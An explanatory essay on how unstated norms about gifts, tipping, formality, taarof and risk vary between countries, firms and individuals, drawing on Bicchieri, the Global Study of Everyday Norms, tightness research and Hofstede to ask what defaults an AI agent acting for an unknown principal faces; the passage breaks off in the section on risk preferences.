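# How unspoken norms differ between cultures, workplaces and individuals, and what an AI should assume when it does not know whom it serves

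## What instructions leave unsaid, and why it differs

A tacit norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people follow without stating it in their instructions. A manager who asks an assistant to book a train seldom adds that the fare should be reasonable, or that the assistant should leave the rest of the inbox alone while looking up the dates. Tacit norms differ between countries and between employers, and even close colleagues may leave different things unsaid. Philosophers and social scientists have studied such norms for decades. The norms now also matter to the makers of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to send messages, place orders and change files on someone's behalf, often with no information about that person.

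Suppose a person types to an AI agent, "Send the client a thank-you gift today." The agent can use the company's account with an online shop and has the client's address. It has no other information, so it doesn't know what country the person is in or how the employer runs things, and it has no earlier conversation to consult.

An instruction to send a client a thank-you gift is easy to understand but leaves almost everything undecided. It doesn't specify a price, and a gift can offend by being cheap or embarrass by being lavish. It doesn't specify the wording of the greeting card, which could use a first name or a title and surname, and could come from the sender or the firm. It also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A bottle of wine suits one client and insults another, and some clients' employers forbid staff to accept presents, so the gift could get the client in trouble. Nor does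 the instruction give permission to charge the company's account. The shop has the company's payment card on file, but the sender may need approval for the purchase or may intend to pay for it herself.

Two senders could type the same seven words and want different gifts. One runs a family business in a place where suppliers and customers exchange presents every season, and where a token gift would seem cold. The other works for a consultancy whose client is a ministry official. A gift of any value could start an inquiry there, so she has in mind a card and perhaps some flowers for the office. Even within the family business, the owner's daughter may find the seasonal hampers old-fashioned and prefer to write a note by hand. An agent that orders the hamper for everyone serves the first sender well but harms the second. The agent could ask, but if it asked about price, item, wording, signature,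 payment and delivery, the sender would have done better to order the gift herself.

Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, distinguishes two ways in which people decide how to behave. On the deliberational route, they consciously weigh consequences. On the heuristic route, which is more usual in familiar settings, they compare the situation with others they remember, and this triggers a stored rule without much thought. People tend to notice the beliefs and preferences behind the rule only when something violates them. On this account, the sender is not being careless, and she may discover that she had a limit on price only when the invoice arrives. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls limits of this kind "background desiderata". These are standards that a user holds without stating them and might not mention even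 if asked about the final goal. A programmer who wants a bug fixed, for instance, takes for granted that the program will stay in the same programming language.

Agents often miss such requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios built around short, ordinary requests, each with an unstated requirement that an agent could discover by exploring a simulated environment. For example, a request to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor calls for removing the internal comments on pricing first. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Agents probably fail less often in daily use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models have come out since. The gift case is harder in one respect, because the two senders have different expectations.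 The scenarios test expectations that people in general share, since reviewers removed requirements that looked like one author's idiosyncrasy.

One remedy is for people to say more. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working on underspecified tasks, agents complied less when constraints were unclear, and they seldom asked for clarification. *AM-Bench* advises users to state which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval before they delegate a task. The paper does not test whether this helps, and Bicchieri's account predicts that it will be difficult, because people cannot easily list limits they do not notice.

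### Norms, laws, values and tastes

In the broad sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* adopts, norms are a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm is narrower and more exact. Take a rule R (return a favour), a type of situation S (someone has done you a favour) and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions. These people know that R exists and applies in S. They also prefer to follow R in S, on condition that they hold two expectations:

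- an empirical expectation, that enough people in P do in fact follow R;
- a normative expectation, that enough people in P think they ought to follow R. Some people need to believe, in addition, that the others may reward or punish them.

Because the preference is conditional, the definition provides a test. If a person came to believe that nobody else followed the rule or expected her to, she would no longer want to follow it.

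The two expectations can differ from each other and from what people privately think. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords questioned said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. She also describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear it because each believes the others think she should. Because everyone conforms, each assumes the others support the norm, and it survives although most people dislike it.

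An AI that learns about people from records such as order histories and sent emails has evidence of how they behave, and so of what they can expect of one another. These records are much weaker evidence of what people think others ought to do. They are weakest on prohibitions, because when people obey a prohibition there is no violation to record. Bicchieri gives the examples of not staring at passers-by and not touching people one hardly knows, which foreigners learn by trial and error. If an agent searches a year of company orders and finds no present to any government client, it cannot tell whether the firm forbids such presents or nobody ever thought of sending one.

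A norm may also lead people to avoid situations where it applies. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he studied them, mended leaking roofs at night so that neighbours could not offer help and create a debt. A gift can also create an obligation, which is one reason the client may not want the parcel. Whether a norm applies also depends on how people classify the situation. Bicchieri notes that the duty to return a favour may lapse if the gift was a bribe.

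Laws are codified and backed by formal penalties, while the penalties for breaking a norm are informal and range from gossip to ostracism. Laws and norms can conflict. Bicchieri imagines a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many citizens condemn bribery, yet it is widespread and tolerated. Someone who knew only the law and a citizen's convictions would probably fail to predict what that citizen does. An agent should also consider that the sender remains liable under the law however common the practice is.

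Values, such as thrift or respect for rank, are convictions about what matters. A person can hold them privately, and they do not determine particular acts. Two equally thrifty managers may disagree about whether thrift rules out a present for a client. Personal tastes and habits do concern particular acts, but they fail Bicchieri's test because they do not depend on what a person expects others to do. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Similarly, a sender who would put lilies in every parcel whatever her colleagues did has a taste for lilies. An agent has to learn that from her, since no study of her country or firm will contain it.

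Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on and much of etiquette. People follow conventions mainly to coordinate, whereas following a social norm often means giving something up. The form of address on the card is closer to a convention, and the restraint on spending the firm's money is closer to a social norm. An agent has to get both right, and the broad sense of "norm" covers both.

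### Principals, defaults and backgrounds

A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an AI acts. Anthropic distinguishes principals, whose instructions a model should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests still count. In the gift case, the sender is a principal, and so is the employer if the company supplied the agent, but the client is a third party. The agent should care whether the parcel embarrasses him, but if he writes back asking for a second bottle, the agent should treat his message as information for the sender, not as an instruction.

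A default is what an AI assumes or does on a point that the principal has not settled. Companies that build models write some defaults down. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains "guidelines" that contextual cues, background knowledge or a user's history can override without an explicit instruction. OpenAI has since revised the text, in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details while controlling their effects on the world, and the 2025 version counts money spent and emails sent among those effects. In one of its examples, which resembles the gift case, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant proposes non-stop flights, a total budget and the use of the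 account, and asks the user to confirm.

When instructions leave something open, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and to avoid trivial questions. This works where reasonable people agree, for example that the gift shouldn't go to the wrong address. It works less well where they differ by background, because the average may suit none of them. A mid-priced gift could look stingy from the family business and improper from the consultancy. Doing nothing is also a default, and it would delay a gift that the sender asked to go out today.

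A principal's background is the country, workplace and personal habits that shape what they leave unsaid. An agent usually has at least a few cues to it, such as a currency, a shop's name or the language of the request. The gift case leaves out these cues to show what the agent assumes without them.

### Society, organization, individual

Backgrounds vary at three levels. Societies differ in whether a gift to a business contact is a courtesy, a duty or a cause for suspicion. Organizations differ in who may spend money, and on what. Individuals differ in how warmly they write and how much embarrassment they will risk. Bicchieri's definition covers the first two directly, because the population that holds a norm may be as large as a nation or as small as a few people. It also helps explain the third, because people differ in how many others they think follow a rule and in how many must follow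 it before they will too. Two colleagues under the same norm may therefore act differently even if they have the same tastes.

Country is at best a rough proxy for culture, though an AI can often guess it from a currency or an address. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, set two conditions for a good proxy: people within a country must resemble one another, and people in different countries must differ. There is reason to expect both, because schools, media and political institutions largely follow national borders. But people migrate, entertainment crosses borders, and some borders never matched a culture. Modern Nigeria, for example, dates from 1914, when the British merged two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

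Taras and his co-authors pooled 558 studies that used the value scales of Geert Hofstede, whose 1980 book popularized national averages of work-related values. About 80% of the variation in values was within countries, and about 20% was between them. Hofstede had found that country accounted for just 4.2% of the variance in answers to his own survey. Taras and his co-authors suggest it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries.

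These results are about self-reported values, and norms may not follow the same pattern. People in one country could have very different convictions and still all know not to eat in a library. Surveys of norms do find differences between countries, so it is still useful to know which country someone is from. But given the 80% figure, we cannot infer a person's values from her nationality.

*How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture* disputes that national culture is strong enough to make all the firms in a country alike. If individuals within a country vary widely, its firms have room to vary too. One piece of evidence is Barry Gerhart's re-analysis of American data, in which differences between organizations explained more of the variance in cultural values than differences between industries did. An agent that knew the gift sender was an American consultant would therefore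 still lack information about her firm's culture.

An AI that works for strangers must know the norms of different groups and guess the sender's background from whatever cues it has. Where the sender's habits, the employer's rules and the customs of the client's country conflict, it must weigh them. It must then choose an action, such as asking, sending something modest, or preparing the order and waiting, based on how much harm each would do under every background the sender might have. Finally, it must learn from whether the sender approves, complains or rewrites the card.

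## How much everyday norms differ between countries

An agent can often guess which country a principal is in, so it matters how much knowing the country reveals about norms. The broadest evidence comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. An everyday norm here is how appropriate people in a society judge an ordinary behavior to be in a given situation, such as eating in a library. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) found that people judge such behavior similarly almost everywhere, and that the remaining differences between societies follow a pattern.

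### What the Global Study measured

Participants answered between July 2023 and May 2024, nearly all of them online. They rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations, 150 combinations in all. The behaviors included talking, eating, laughing out loud, crying, flirting, arguing and using a mobile phone, and the situations included a funeral, a job interview, a workplace, a library, a bus and a party. Participants used a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 to 2.5. Each participant rated a random subset of the combinations. On average, about 54 people in a society rated each combination, and the mean of their ratings is that society's norm.

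The researchers also asked smaller random groups why someone might disapprove of each behavior. Participants chose the main problem: the behavior is vulgar (coarse or indecent), it is inconsiderate (it has bad consequences for others), or it lacks sense (it does the person doing it no good). They could also say that nobody would disapprove, or that the problem was something else.

Eriksson and his co-authors used nine dilemmas to measure what they call individualistic morality. Each sets a concern for individuals, such as sparing them pain, against a concern for the group, such as loyalty, authority or purity. In one, respondents judge what is right when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their own kin. A society scores high if its members tend to put the individual first. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

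### Similar rankings, systematic differences

Societies rank the 150 combinations in much the same order. On global average, shouting in anger, cursing and arguing are the least accepted behaviours, and eating and talking are the most accepted. In Mälardalen University's press release *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Eriksson gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people all over the world consider inappropriate at a funeral and appropriate on the street. He says the study found "the opposite" of the enormous cultural differences that readers might expect.

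People also agree on what is wrong with a behavior. The researchers split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half and compared the reasons people gave for each combination. The two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense, where 1 is perfect agreement. A Swede and an Ethiopian are therefore likely to agree that laughing out loud in a library disturbs readers, though they may differ on how much that matters.

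The remaining differences are systematic, and societies with a more individualistic morality are more permissive overall. Each additional point of individualistic morality goes with an average rating 0.28 higher across all behaviors and situations. Ethiopia and Sweden are 3.2 points apart in individualistic morality, which predicts a gap of about 0.9 between their average ratings on a scale five points wide. Across 71 societies, individualistic morality accounts for 57% of the variance in overall permissiveness, according to a chart by Eriksson and colleagues. The result held when they adjusted for national income and for similarities between neighboring or linguistically related societies.

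The type of concern then modifies this general effect:

| Concern | Combination that raises it | Share of the concern that depends on the situation | Extra effect of individualistic morality on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgarity | Kissing in a job interview | 9% | +0.04 |
| Inconsiderateness | Laughing out loud in a library | 60% | −0.09 for generally inconsiderate behaviors; −0.10 for behaviors inconsiderate in that situation |
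| Lacking sense | Reading a newspaper at the movies | 79% | −0.07 |

A positive number means that individualistic societies are even more permissive about such behavior than they are in general, and a negative number means that they are less so. Sweden, for example, is slightly more tolerant of kissing than its general permissiveness would predict, and less tolerant of noise in a library. Because these numbers are adjustments to the general effect of 0.28, the finding that individualistic societies are "stricter" on inconsiderate conduct mostly means that their lead in permissiveness shrinks. It would disappear only where the concern is strong. Consistent with this, the researchers advise that someone moving to a less individualistic society may find norms somewhat stricter, particularly on vulgar behavior and less so on inconsiderate behavior.

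The effect of lacking sense has a different source. Eriksson and his co-authors expected that people who rely less on traditional authorities would be more likely to infer that unusual behavior is wrong. When they added ratings of how common each behavior is, the coefficient for lacking sense fell from −0.07 to −0.01, which suggests that the effect came from how unusual the behaviors were. This bears on Bicchieri's distinction between what people expect others to do and what they think others approve of. Common behaviors tend to be approved of everywhere (the correlation is 0.84), but the link is stronger in individualistic societies. An agent that infers norms from records of what people do should therefore be somewhat more reliable in Sweden than in Ethiopia.

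Small average differences between countries can still matter to an agent when a behavior is borderline. A behavior that people in Sweden rate at 0.4 could fall below zero in Ethiopia. But a shift of 0.9 would leave a behavior rated 2 clearly acceptable and one rated −2 unacceptable, so knowing the country adds little for conduct that nearly everyone accepts or nearly everyone rejects.

### Guessing a norm from the situation

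The third column of the table reports what the researchers call situational dependence. This is the share of the variation in a concern, across the 150 combinations, that comes from the situation or from how the situation and the behavior combine, rather than from the behavior alone.

The remainder is 9% for vulgarity, so someone who knows that the behavior is cursing can predict fairly well whether people will find it vulgar, without knowing where it happens. It is 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense, so those judgments depend mostly on the setting. Laughing, for example, is not a problem in itself, and reading a newspaper is odd only in places such as a cinema or a job interview.

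An agent that knows the situation but not the society can therefore estimate a norm fairly well. Once the researchers set aside how acceptable each behavior is in general, global ratings were lower in situations where more people called the behavior inconsiderate or lacking in sense, with a correlation of −0.95. But an agent cannot learn from a global average how heavily a particular principal's society weighs a concern. The risk of misjudging this is greatest with vulgarity, where a more private or relaxed setting does little to remove the objection. An agent drafting a joke for a stranger could reasonably leave out swearing in any setting, but would need to know the occasion to judge whether a joke is welcome at all.

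Asking people what matters to them only partly helps. The researchers compared how relevant participants said each concern was with how strongly it predicted the ratings in their society. Across societies, the correlation was 0.84 for inconsiderateness, 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lacking sense. People seem to know that they care about disturbing others but to be much less aware of how far indecency or plain oddness affects their judgment, so a principal's own account of her limits may leave those out.

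### Change over twenty years

Twelve of the behaviors and all ten situations come from an earlier survey that the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues conducted between 2000 and 2003. Eriksson and his co-authors compared the two surveys. Their main comparison covers 22 societies, and using all the data adds four more.

Most norms have barely changed since around 2000. People still find the same behaviors inappropriate, and the overall shift toward permissiveness that gives the paper its title is only 0.03 on a scale that spans five points. A different choice of twelve behaviors could easily have produced a shift of zero or a slightly negative one. The changes in single behaviors are larger. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by 0.56 on average, and listening to music on headphones gained 0.48. Arguing lost 0.31 and flirting lost 0.34, with declines in more than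 80% of the societies. The change for crying is more than half the gap of 0.9 that the model predicts between Ethiopia and Sweden for behavior in general.

The researchers predicted that as the world moved toward individualistic morality, people would become more tolerant of vulgar behavior and less tolerant of inconsiderate behavior. The second prediction held for behaviors that people generally find inconsiderate, but the first failed because ratings of vulgar behaviors fell. Their explanation, which the John Templeton Foundation repeats in its summary of the study, is that people now see vulgarity as a way of making others uncomfortable, and so as a lack of care. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it fits flirting much better than cursing. They list cursing among the vulgar behaviors that became less accepted, yet their own figures show that its rating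 rose by 0.09 on average and that it became more acceptable in 59% of the societies.

The data cover only two points in time, so we can't tell whether these changes came gradually or in a few recent years. An AI that relied on a guide to manners from 2003 would still be mostly right about libraries and funerals, but somewhat out of date about crying, headphones and flirting.

### Tight and loose cultures

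In 2011 Gelfand and her colleagues used the earlier survey to place 33 nations on a scale from tight to loose. Tight cultures have stronger norms and tolerate less deviance than loose ones. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Understanding Cultural Differences Around Social Norms*, Gelfand puts Japan and Singapore toward the tight end and Greece and Brazil toward the loose end. She and her colleagues found that nations that had faced more threats, such as war, disease and scarce resources, tended to have tighter cultures. One explanation is that people under threat need to coordinate, so they have more reason to enforce rules.

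Several findings count against using a nation's overall tightness to decide how cautious an agent should be. A tight country may not call for caution about every unstated rule, and a loose one may not always leave more room for error.

The most damaging criticism concerns the measurement. Gelfand's tightness scale has six items, which *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity* describes as assessing how pervasive, clearly defined and reliably imposed social norms are within a nation. Respondents are thus giving their impression of their society. Their ratings of particular behaviors separately measure how much people actually rule out. A 2026 preprint, *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences*, compares the two measures in 83 societies and finds a correlation of only 0.10. The preprint's supplement reports a correlation of 0.05 for the same comparison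 in Gelfand's original data, which covers 32 societies.

Japanese respondents see their society as much tighter than Brazilians see theirs (4.35 against 3.57), but the two countries have the same strictness score, 0.51. Singapore has the highest perceived tightness of all 83 societies but scores as slightly more lenient than the United States on everyday behavior. An agent that treated every small liberty as forbidden because of Singapore's reputation would be overcautious on average. The reputation may still indicate how reliably people follow the rules that exist, since the preprint found that perceived tightness, but not strictness, was linked to lower homicide rates and COVID-19 mortality.

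Tightness also varies by subject. *Domain-specific tightness* (Eriksson, Hazin and colleagues, 2022) examines why people generally perceive Sweden as relatively tight although it is very permissive about sexual relations and gender roles. It found that Sweden is tighter than the United States only for certain kinds of norm. A national score averages over such differences, so an agent that is about to spend money or address a client needs to know about the norms in that domain.

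Tightness also varies within a country. *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* reports a ranking of the 50 American states in which Mississippi and Alabama are among the tightest and California and Oregon among the loosest. In *A Powerful Force That Shapes All of our Decisions*, Gelfand told Scientific American that organizations and even households differ in tightness, and that the working class is tighter than the upper class.

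National tightness may not predict how people respond to norms either. Campaigns often try to change conduct by telling people what others do, and the preprint *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports that this does not work better in tight nations.

The researcher Irem Uz proposed a different index, which measures how much people's answers vary within a country. A society counts as loose if its members disagree. This is arguably the most useful version for an AI that doesn't know whom it serves, because it indicates how safely the AI can apply a national average to a stranger. A country could be strict on average and still contain many people who ignore the rules, or be lenient on average while everyone agrees on the few limits.

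### Hofstede's dimensions and their critics

Managers and consultants more often use the dimensions of Geert Hofstede, whose value scales the previous section mentioned. Hofstede worked for IBM, which surveyed its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. Comparing 117,000 answers from matched groups of staff, he reduced the differences between countries to four dimensions:

- power distance, or how far people with little power expect and accept that power is unequal;
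- individualism as opposed to collectivism, which differs from the individualistic morality of the Global Study in being about ties to groups, and not about which moral concern wins in a conflict;
- uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity and the unexpected;
- masculinity, or a preference for achievement and assertiveness over cooperation and care.

Later work added long-term orientation and indulgence. Each country has a score on each dimension, usually between 1 and 100. For power distance, Austria scores 11, the United States 40 and Guatemala 95.

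The main objection to Hofstede's study concerns its sample. Using one company held employer and type of job roughly constant, which left nationality as the main difference between respondents. But the respondents were largely men in sales and engineering at an elite multinational, and critics doubt that they represent their nations. Someone in Guatemala who chose to work for an American computer company in 1970 may have been unusual in the very ways Hofstede wanted to measure. Another critic, Galit Ailon, tested Hofstede's book against its own assumptions and found inconsistencies in both theory and method. Hofstede replied to his critics, and the debate continued for some time.

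Even if the scores are right about nations, they do not describe individuals. Hofstede accepted this, and also warned that his dimensions are not suitable for comparing organizations within one country. A Japanese person may be comfortable with uncertainty even though Japan scores high on avoiding it. Such exceptions must be common, since Taras and his co-authors found that most of the variation in these values is within countries.

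The scores are also a poor guide to specific conduct because they summarize values. A high score for power distance, for example, does not show whether an assistant may phone a director on a Sunday. Ratings of a behavior in its situation are better evidence for that, and they are the Global Study's main advantage over both Hofstede's dimensions and the tightness scale.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

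The Global Study's samples do not represent national populations. Local researchers recruited whoever they could reach by email, social media or survey companies. Participants were 27 years old on average, 58% were women, and at least 55% were students. Eriksson and his co-authors report two checks on the samples. Their figures for religious belief and for views on abortion, divorce and homosexuality correlate at 0.81 and 0.72 with those from representative surveys, and students and non-students hardly differ in individualistic morality. Both checks are about moral values, so they do not show that a student in Lima judges phone calls at work the way a fifty-year-old manager there would, and the manager is more likely to delegate purchases to an agent.

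Participants also had to pass an attention check by ticking two particular boxes as instructed and promising to answer carefully. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 passed, and pass rates differed widely between societies. Inattentive people answer partly at random, which could make a society look more moderate than it is. When the researchers repeated their analyses with only those who passed, the differences between societies were much the same. But whether people had become more or less tolerant over time of behavior that is inconsiderate in a specific situation depended on whether the sample included those who failed.

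Scores for individualistic morality are only partly comparable across societies. The researchers found that answers to the nine dilemmas are related to one another in a similar way everywhere, but that some dilemmas draw higher or lower answers in certain societies for reasons other than underlying morality. They advise caution in comparing scores, so the distance between Ethiopia and Sweden is approximate. Researchers in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia also had to drop two of the dilemmas, and the team estimated the missing answers statistically from the others.

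Estimates for a single behavior in a single society are the least reliable. They are based on 54 ratings on average, but the number ranges from 1 to 217. Researchers have used these ratings to test what language models know about norms, and a model whose answer differs from an estimate based on few ratings is not necessarily wrong.

The ratings may not capture social norms in Bicchieri's sense either, because participants rating a behavior's appropriateness may be giving their private opinions rather than their expectations about others. The study also leaves out what happens to people who break a norm, which may matter more to a principal than the average rating.

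For an AI agent, the survey's largest gap is its subject matter. It covers things people do in the presence of others, and an agent does almost none of them. It has no questions about how much of an employer's money one may spend, whether one may open a colleague's files, or what one may give a client. The closest it comes is bargaining. Eriksson and his co-authors also note that they did not study settings where rank or group membership matters, and that concerns about authority and loyalty are probably important there. The thank-you gift belongs in such a setting, since it goes from a firm to a client and perhaps to an official. Agreement about wearing headphones at a funeral is therefore weak evidence that people also agree about the gift.

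## Differences in spending, formality, risk and property

Other researchers have measured how people spend money, address one another, take chances and treat other people's property, which the Global Study of Everyday Norms leaves out. A principal's country is a useful guide to tipping and ritual politeness but a poor guide to willingness to take risks, which varies far more among people within a country than between national averages. Researchers have found large national differences in how people treat others' property, but they disagree about what the studies measured.

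### Spending

YouGov's *Americans will tip poor or terrible restaurant service, while Europeans will not* reports the tipping habits of diners in the United States and seven European countries.

| Country | Diners who normally tip waiters | Most common tip among those who ever tip |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 78% | 10% |
| United States | 77% | 20% |
| Britain | 59% | 10% |
| Spain | 47% | 5% |
| France | 37% | 5% |
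| Sweden | 34% | 10% |
| Italy | 27% | 5% |
| Denmark | 24% | 10% |

If someone asks an agent to pay a restaurant bill and "leave the usual tip", the agent could add 20% in New York. In Copenhagen that would be unusual, because nearly all Danish diners leave less and a third never tip waiters.

Countries also differ in how much tipping depends on service. In both Germany and the United States, 80% of tippers tip every time or most times after good service. But one in five American tippers who have had "terrible" service still tipped every time or most times, compared with 2–8% in the European countries. An agent that had observed tipping only after good service would conclude that Germans and Americans follow the same rule.

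Asking people why they tip would not help much. In all eight countries the most common reason is to reward good service, and 56% of American tippers give it. Yet 15% of those Americans still tip regularly after terrible service. Ofer Azar, who studied tipping in the United States and Israel, concluded that people tip mainly because they want to show gratitude, want to conform to the social norm and know that waiters depend on tips. The desire to conform fits Bicchieri's account of social norms.

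These figures are self-reports, and results vary between surveys. Science Norway's *Norwegians and Americans have different views on tipping* cites a Pew Research survey in which about 15% was the most common restaurant tip in the United States and only 2% of Americans said they usually leave nothing. Both surveys support leaving a tip in an American restaurant, but they don't establish whether it should be 15% or 20%.

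Haggling is harder to compare. The Global Study collected ratings of how appropriate bargaining is in various situations, but these don't show how much to offer, which an agent told to "buy the desk I found online" also needs to know. Paying the asking price could make the buyer look naive in one market, and offering half of it could insult the seller in another.

The nearest large comparison of gift-giving concerns private life. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, asked people in 76 countries to imagine that they were lost and a stranger took them to their destination. Respondents chose a thank-you present from six options worth between 5 and 30 euros, or the local equivalent. The researchers combined this choice with answers to a question about willingness to return favors. About 12% of the variation in the combined measure was between countries,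 so two people from the same country can easily disagree about how generous to be. A company's gift to a client raises a further problem because the client may be able to repay it with a contract.

Whether a gift is a bribe depends largely on its purpose, so a cheap present can be a bribe if the giver wants a decision in return, and an expensive one may be innocent. Because purpose is hard to prove, many organizations also limit the value of gifts. US federal employees, for example, may generally accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from the same source. If an AI is told to "send the client a thank-you gift", a $30 box of chocolates would be unremarkable for most private customers but over the limit for a federal employee.

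Surveys about bribery do not show where a gift becomes a bribe. *Alternative Systems* draws on the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which asked 128,839 people in 83 countries whether "someone accepting a bribe in the course of their duties" is ever justifiable. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as a bribe, so two people could both answer "never" and disagree about whether a box of chocolates is one. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) describes an experiment in which, for instance, a participant in Britain plays an investor who can bribe a public servant in Kenya, and a participant in the United States can pay to report it. The experiment can show how people respond to bribery, but the researchers decided in advance which payments were bribes. An agent would do better to look up the recipient's gift policy than to guess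 from national attitudes.

### Formality

Some languages make a writer choose a level of formality before finishing the first sentence. English has one word for "you", while German has the formal *Sie* and the familiar *du*, and French and Persian have similar pairs. If a principal types "Ask Thomas whether Friday works" in English, and Thomas is a German client, an agent writing to him in German has to choose between *Sie* and *du*. The first name is weak evidence for *du*, because the principal may write to Thomas more formally than she talks about him. A bank and a start-up in the same German city may also choose differently.

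Ritual refusal is harder for an outsider, because the words do not carry their usual meaning. In Iran it is part of taarof, a system of politeness in which people offer, decline and insist out of courtesy. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, illustrate it with a taxi ride, which goes roughly like this:

1. At the end of the ride the driver says, "Be my guest this time."
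2. The passenger recognizes this as a courtesy, declines and asks to pay.
3. The driver may repeat the offer, and the passenger insists.
4. The passenger pays.

In Iran, a driver may refuse the fare out of politeness while still expecting to be paid. A foreigner who thanks him and gets out has been polite by his own standards, but has taken a ride without paying for it. An AI agent that a traveler had told to "settle up with the driver" could make the same mistake. If the driver messaged back that the ride was on him, the agent could thank him and close the matter in many countries, but in Iran it should press him to take the money.

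Compliments, seats, invitations and restaurant bills prompt similar exchanges, each with its own expected ending. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first and may then accept. But a chief executive should take the traditional tea that an employee has brought in for everyone, because declining could seem disrespectful. A guest who has refused chocolate several times should accept it when the host says he won't take no for an answer, even if the guest doesn't intend to eat it. Refusing first is not a safe rule, because the right reply depends on rank, the setting and how far the exchange has gone.

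Gohari Sadr and her co-authors built a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios to test whether language models can do this. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model writes the reply. The researchers based the expected behavior on academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. Taarof is expected in 70% of them and out of place in the rest, which penalizes a model that refuses everything. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and its judgments matched human ones in 94% of the 50 cases the researchers checked.

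They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 people who were not Iranian, and 11 heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from family while living elsewhere.

| Who answered | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when taarof is out of place |
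|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Llama 3 scored highest of the models where taarof was expected, at 41.7%, followed by Dorna at 40.7%. DeepSeek V3 scored 36.6%. The models performed about as well as people who had not grown up with the custom, and made the same mistake of taking offers and compliments at face value. Their replies were seldom rude. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, so a developer who checked only for politeness would have missed most of the failures.

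Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's by 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 25. Mentioning Iran in an English prompt had much less effect. Removing the mention hardly changed these three models' scores, though it lowered Llama 3's by almost 12 points. The larger models could therefore handle taarof better than their English answers showed. An Iranian user who wrote to them in English would have received worse service than one who wrote in Persian, even if she had said where she was.

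Some correct answers were based on bad reasoning. Both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 13 points higher when the user in the scenario was a woman. In one restaurant scenario, GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying, but its stated reason was that men customarily cover the meal. The expected behavior in these scenarios is the same for men and women, so this reasoning is likely to produce wrong answers when the user is a man.

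On the taarof cases among 105 scenarios that the researchers had held back, Llama 3's score rose from 37.2% to 57.6% when the prompt included twelve worked examples, and to 79.5% after the researchers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, a method called Direct Preference Optimization. The last score is close to the native speakers' score, but GPT-4 wrote some of the training pairs and also judged the results, so part of the gain may come from Llama 3 learning what GPT-4 accepts.

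The benchmark also tests only single replies, although taarof takes several turns, and its human groups were small. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may do better. Native speakers departed from the expected answer in almost a fifth of the taarof cases, so an agent that always gave that answer would sometimes seem too ceremonious to an Iranian.

### Risk

Two colleagues in the same office might each tell an agent, "Get me to Lisbon for Monday's meeting as cheaply as you can," without thinking to mention how much risk of delay they would accept. One would happily take a 45-minute connection to save money. The other would rather pay more for a direct flight, and would be appalled to find that a single delay could make her miss the meeting.

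The best evidence on how such attitudes vary is the Global Preference Survey, the source of the question about the thank-you present. It covered 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012. Its samples, typically 1,000 people per country, were nationally representative, which is a major advantage over the student-heavy samples of the Global Study.

Falk and colleagues measured risk-taking in two ways. In the first, respondents imagined choosing between a lottery, with an even chance of winning a fixed sum or nothing, and a smaller sum for certain. Anyone who chose the lottery was offered a higher certain sum in the next question, and anyone who chose the certain sum was offered a lower one. After five choices, the researchers knew roughly which certain sum a person found as attractive as the lottery. The lower that sum, the more averse the person is to risk. The researchers scaled the amounts to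 each country's median household income so that the stakes felt similar everywhere.

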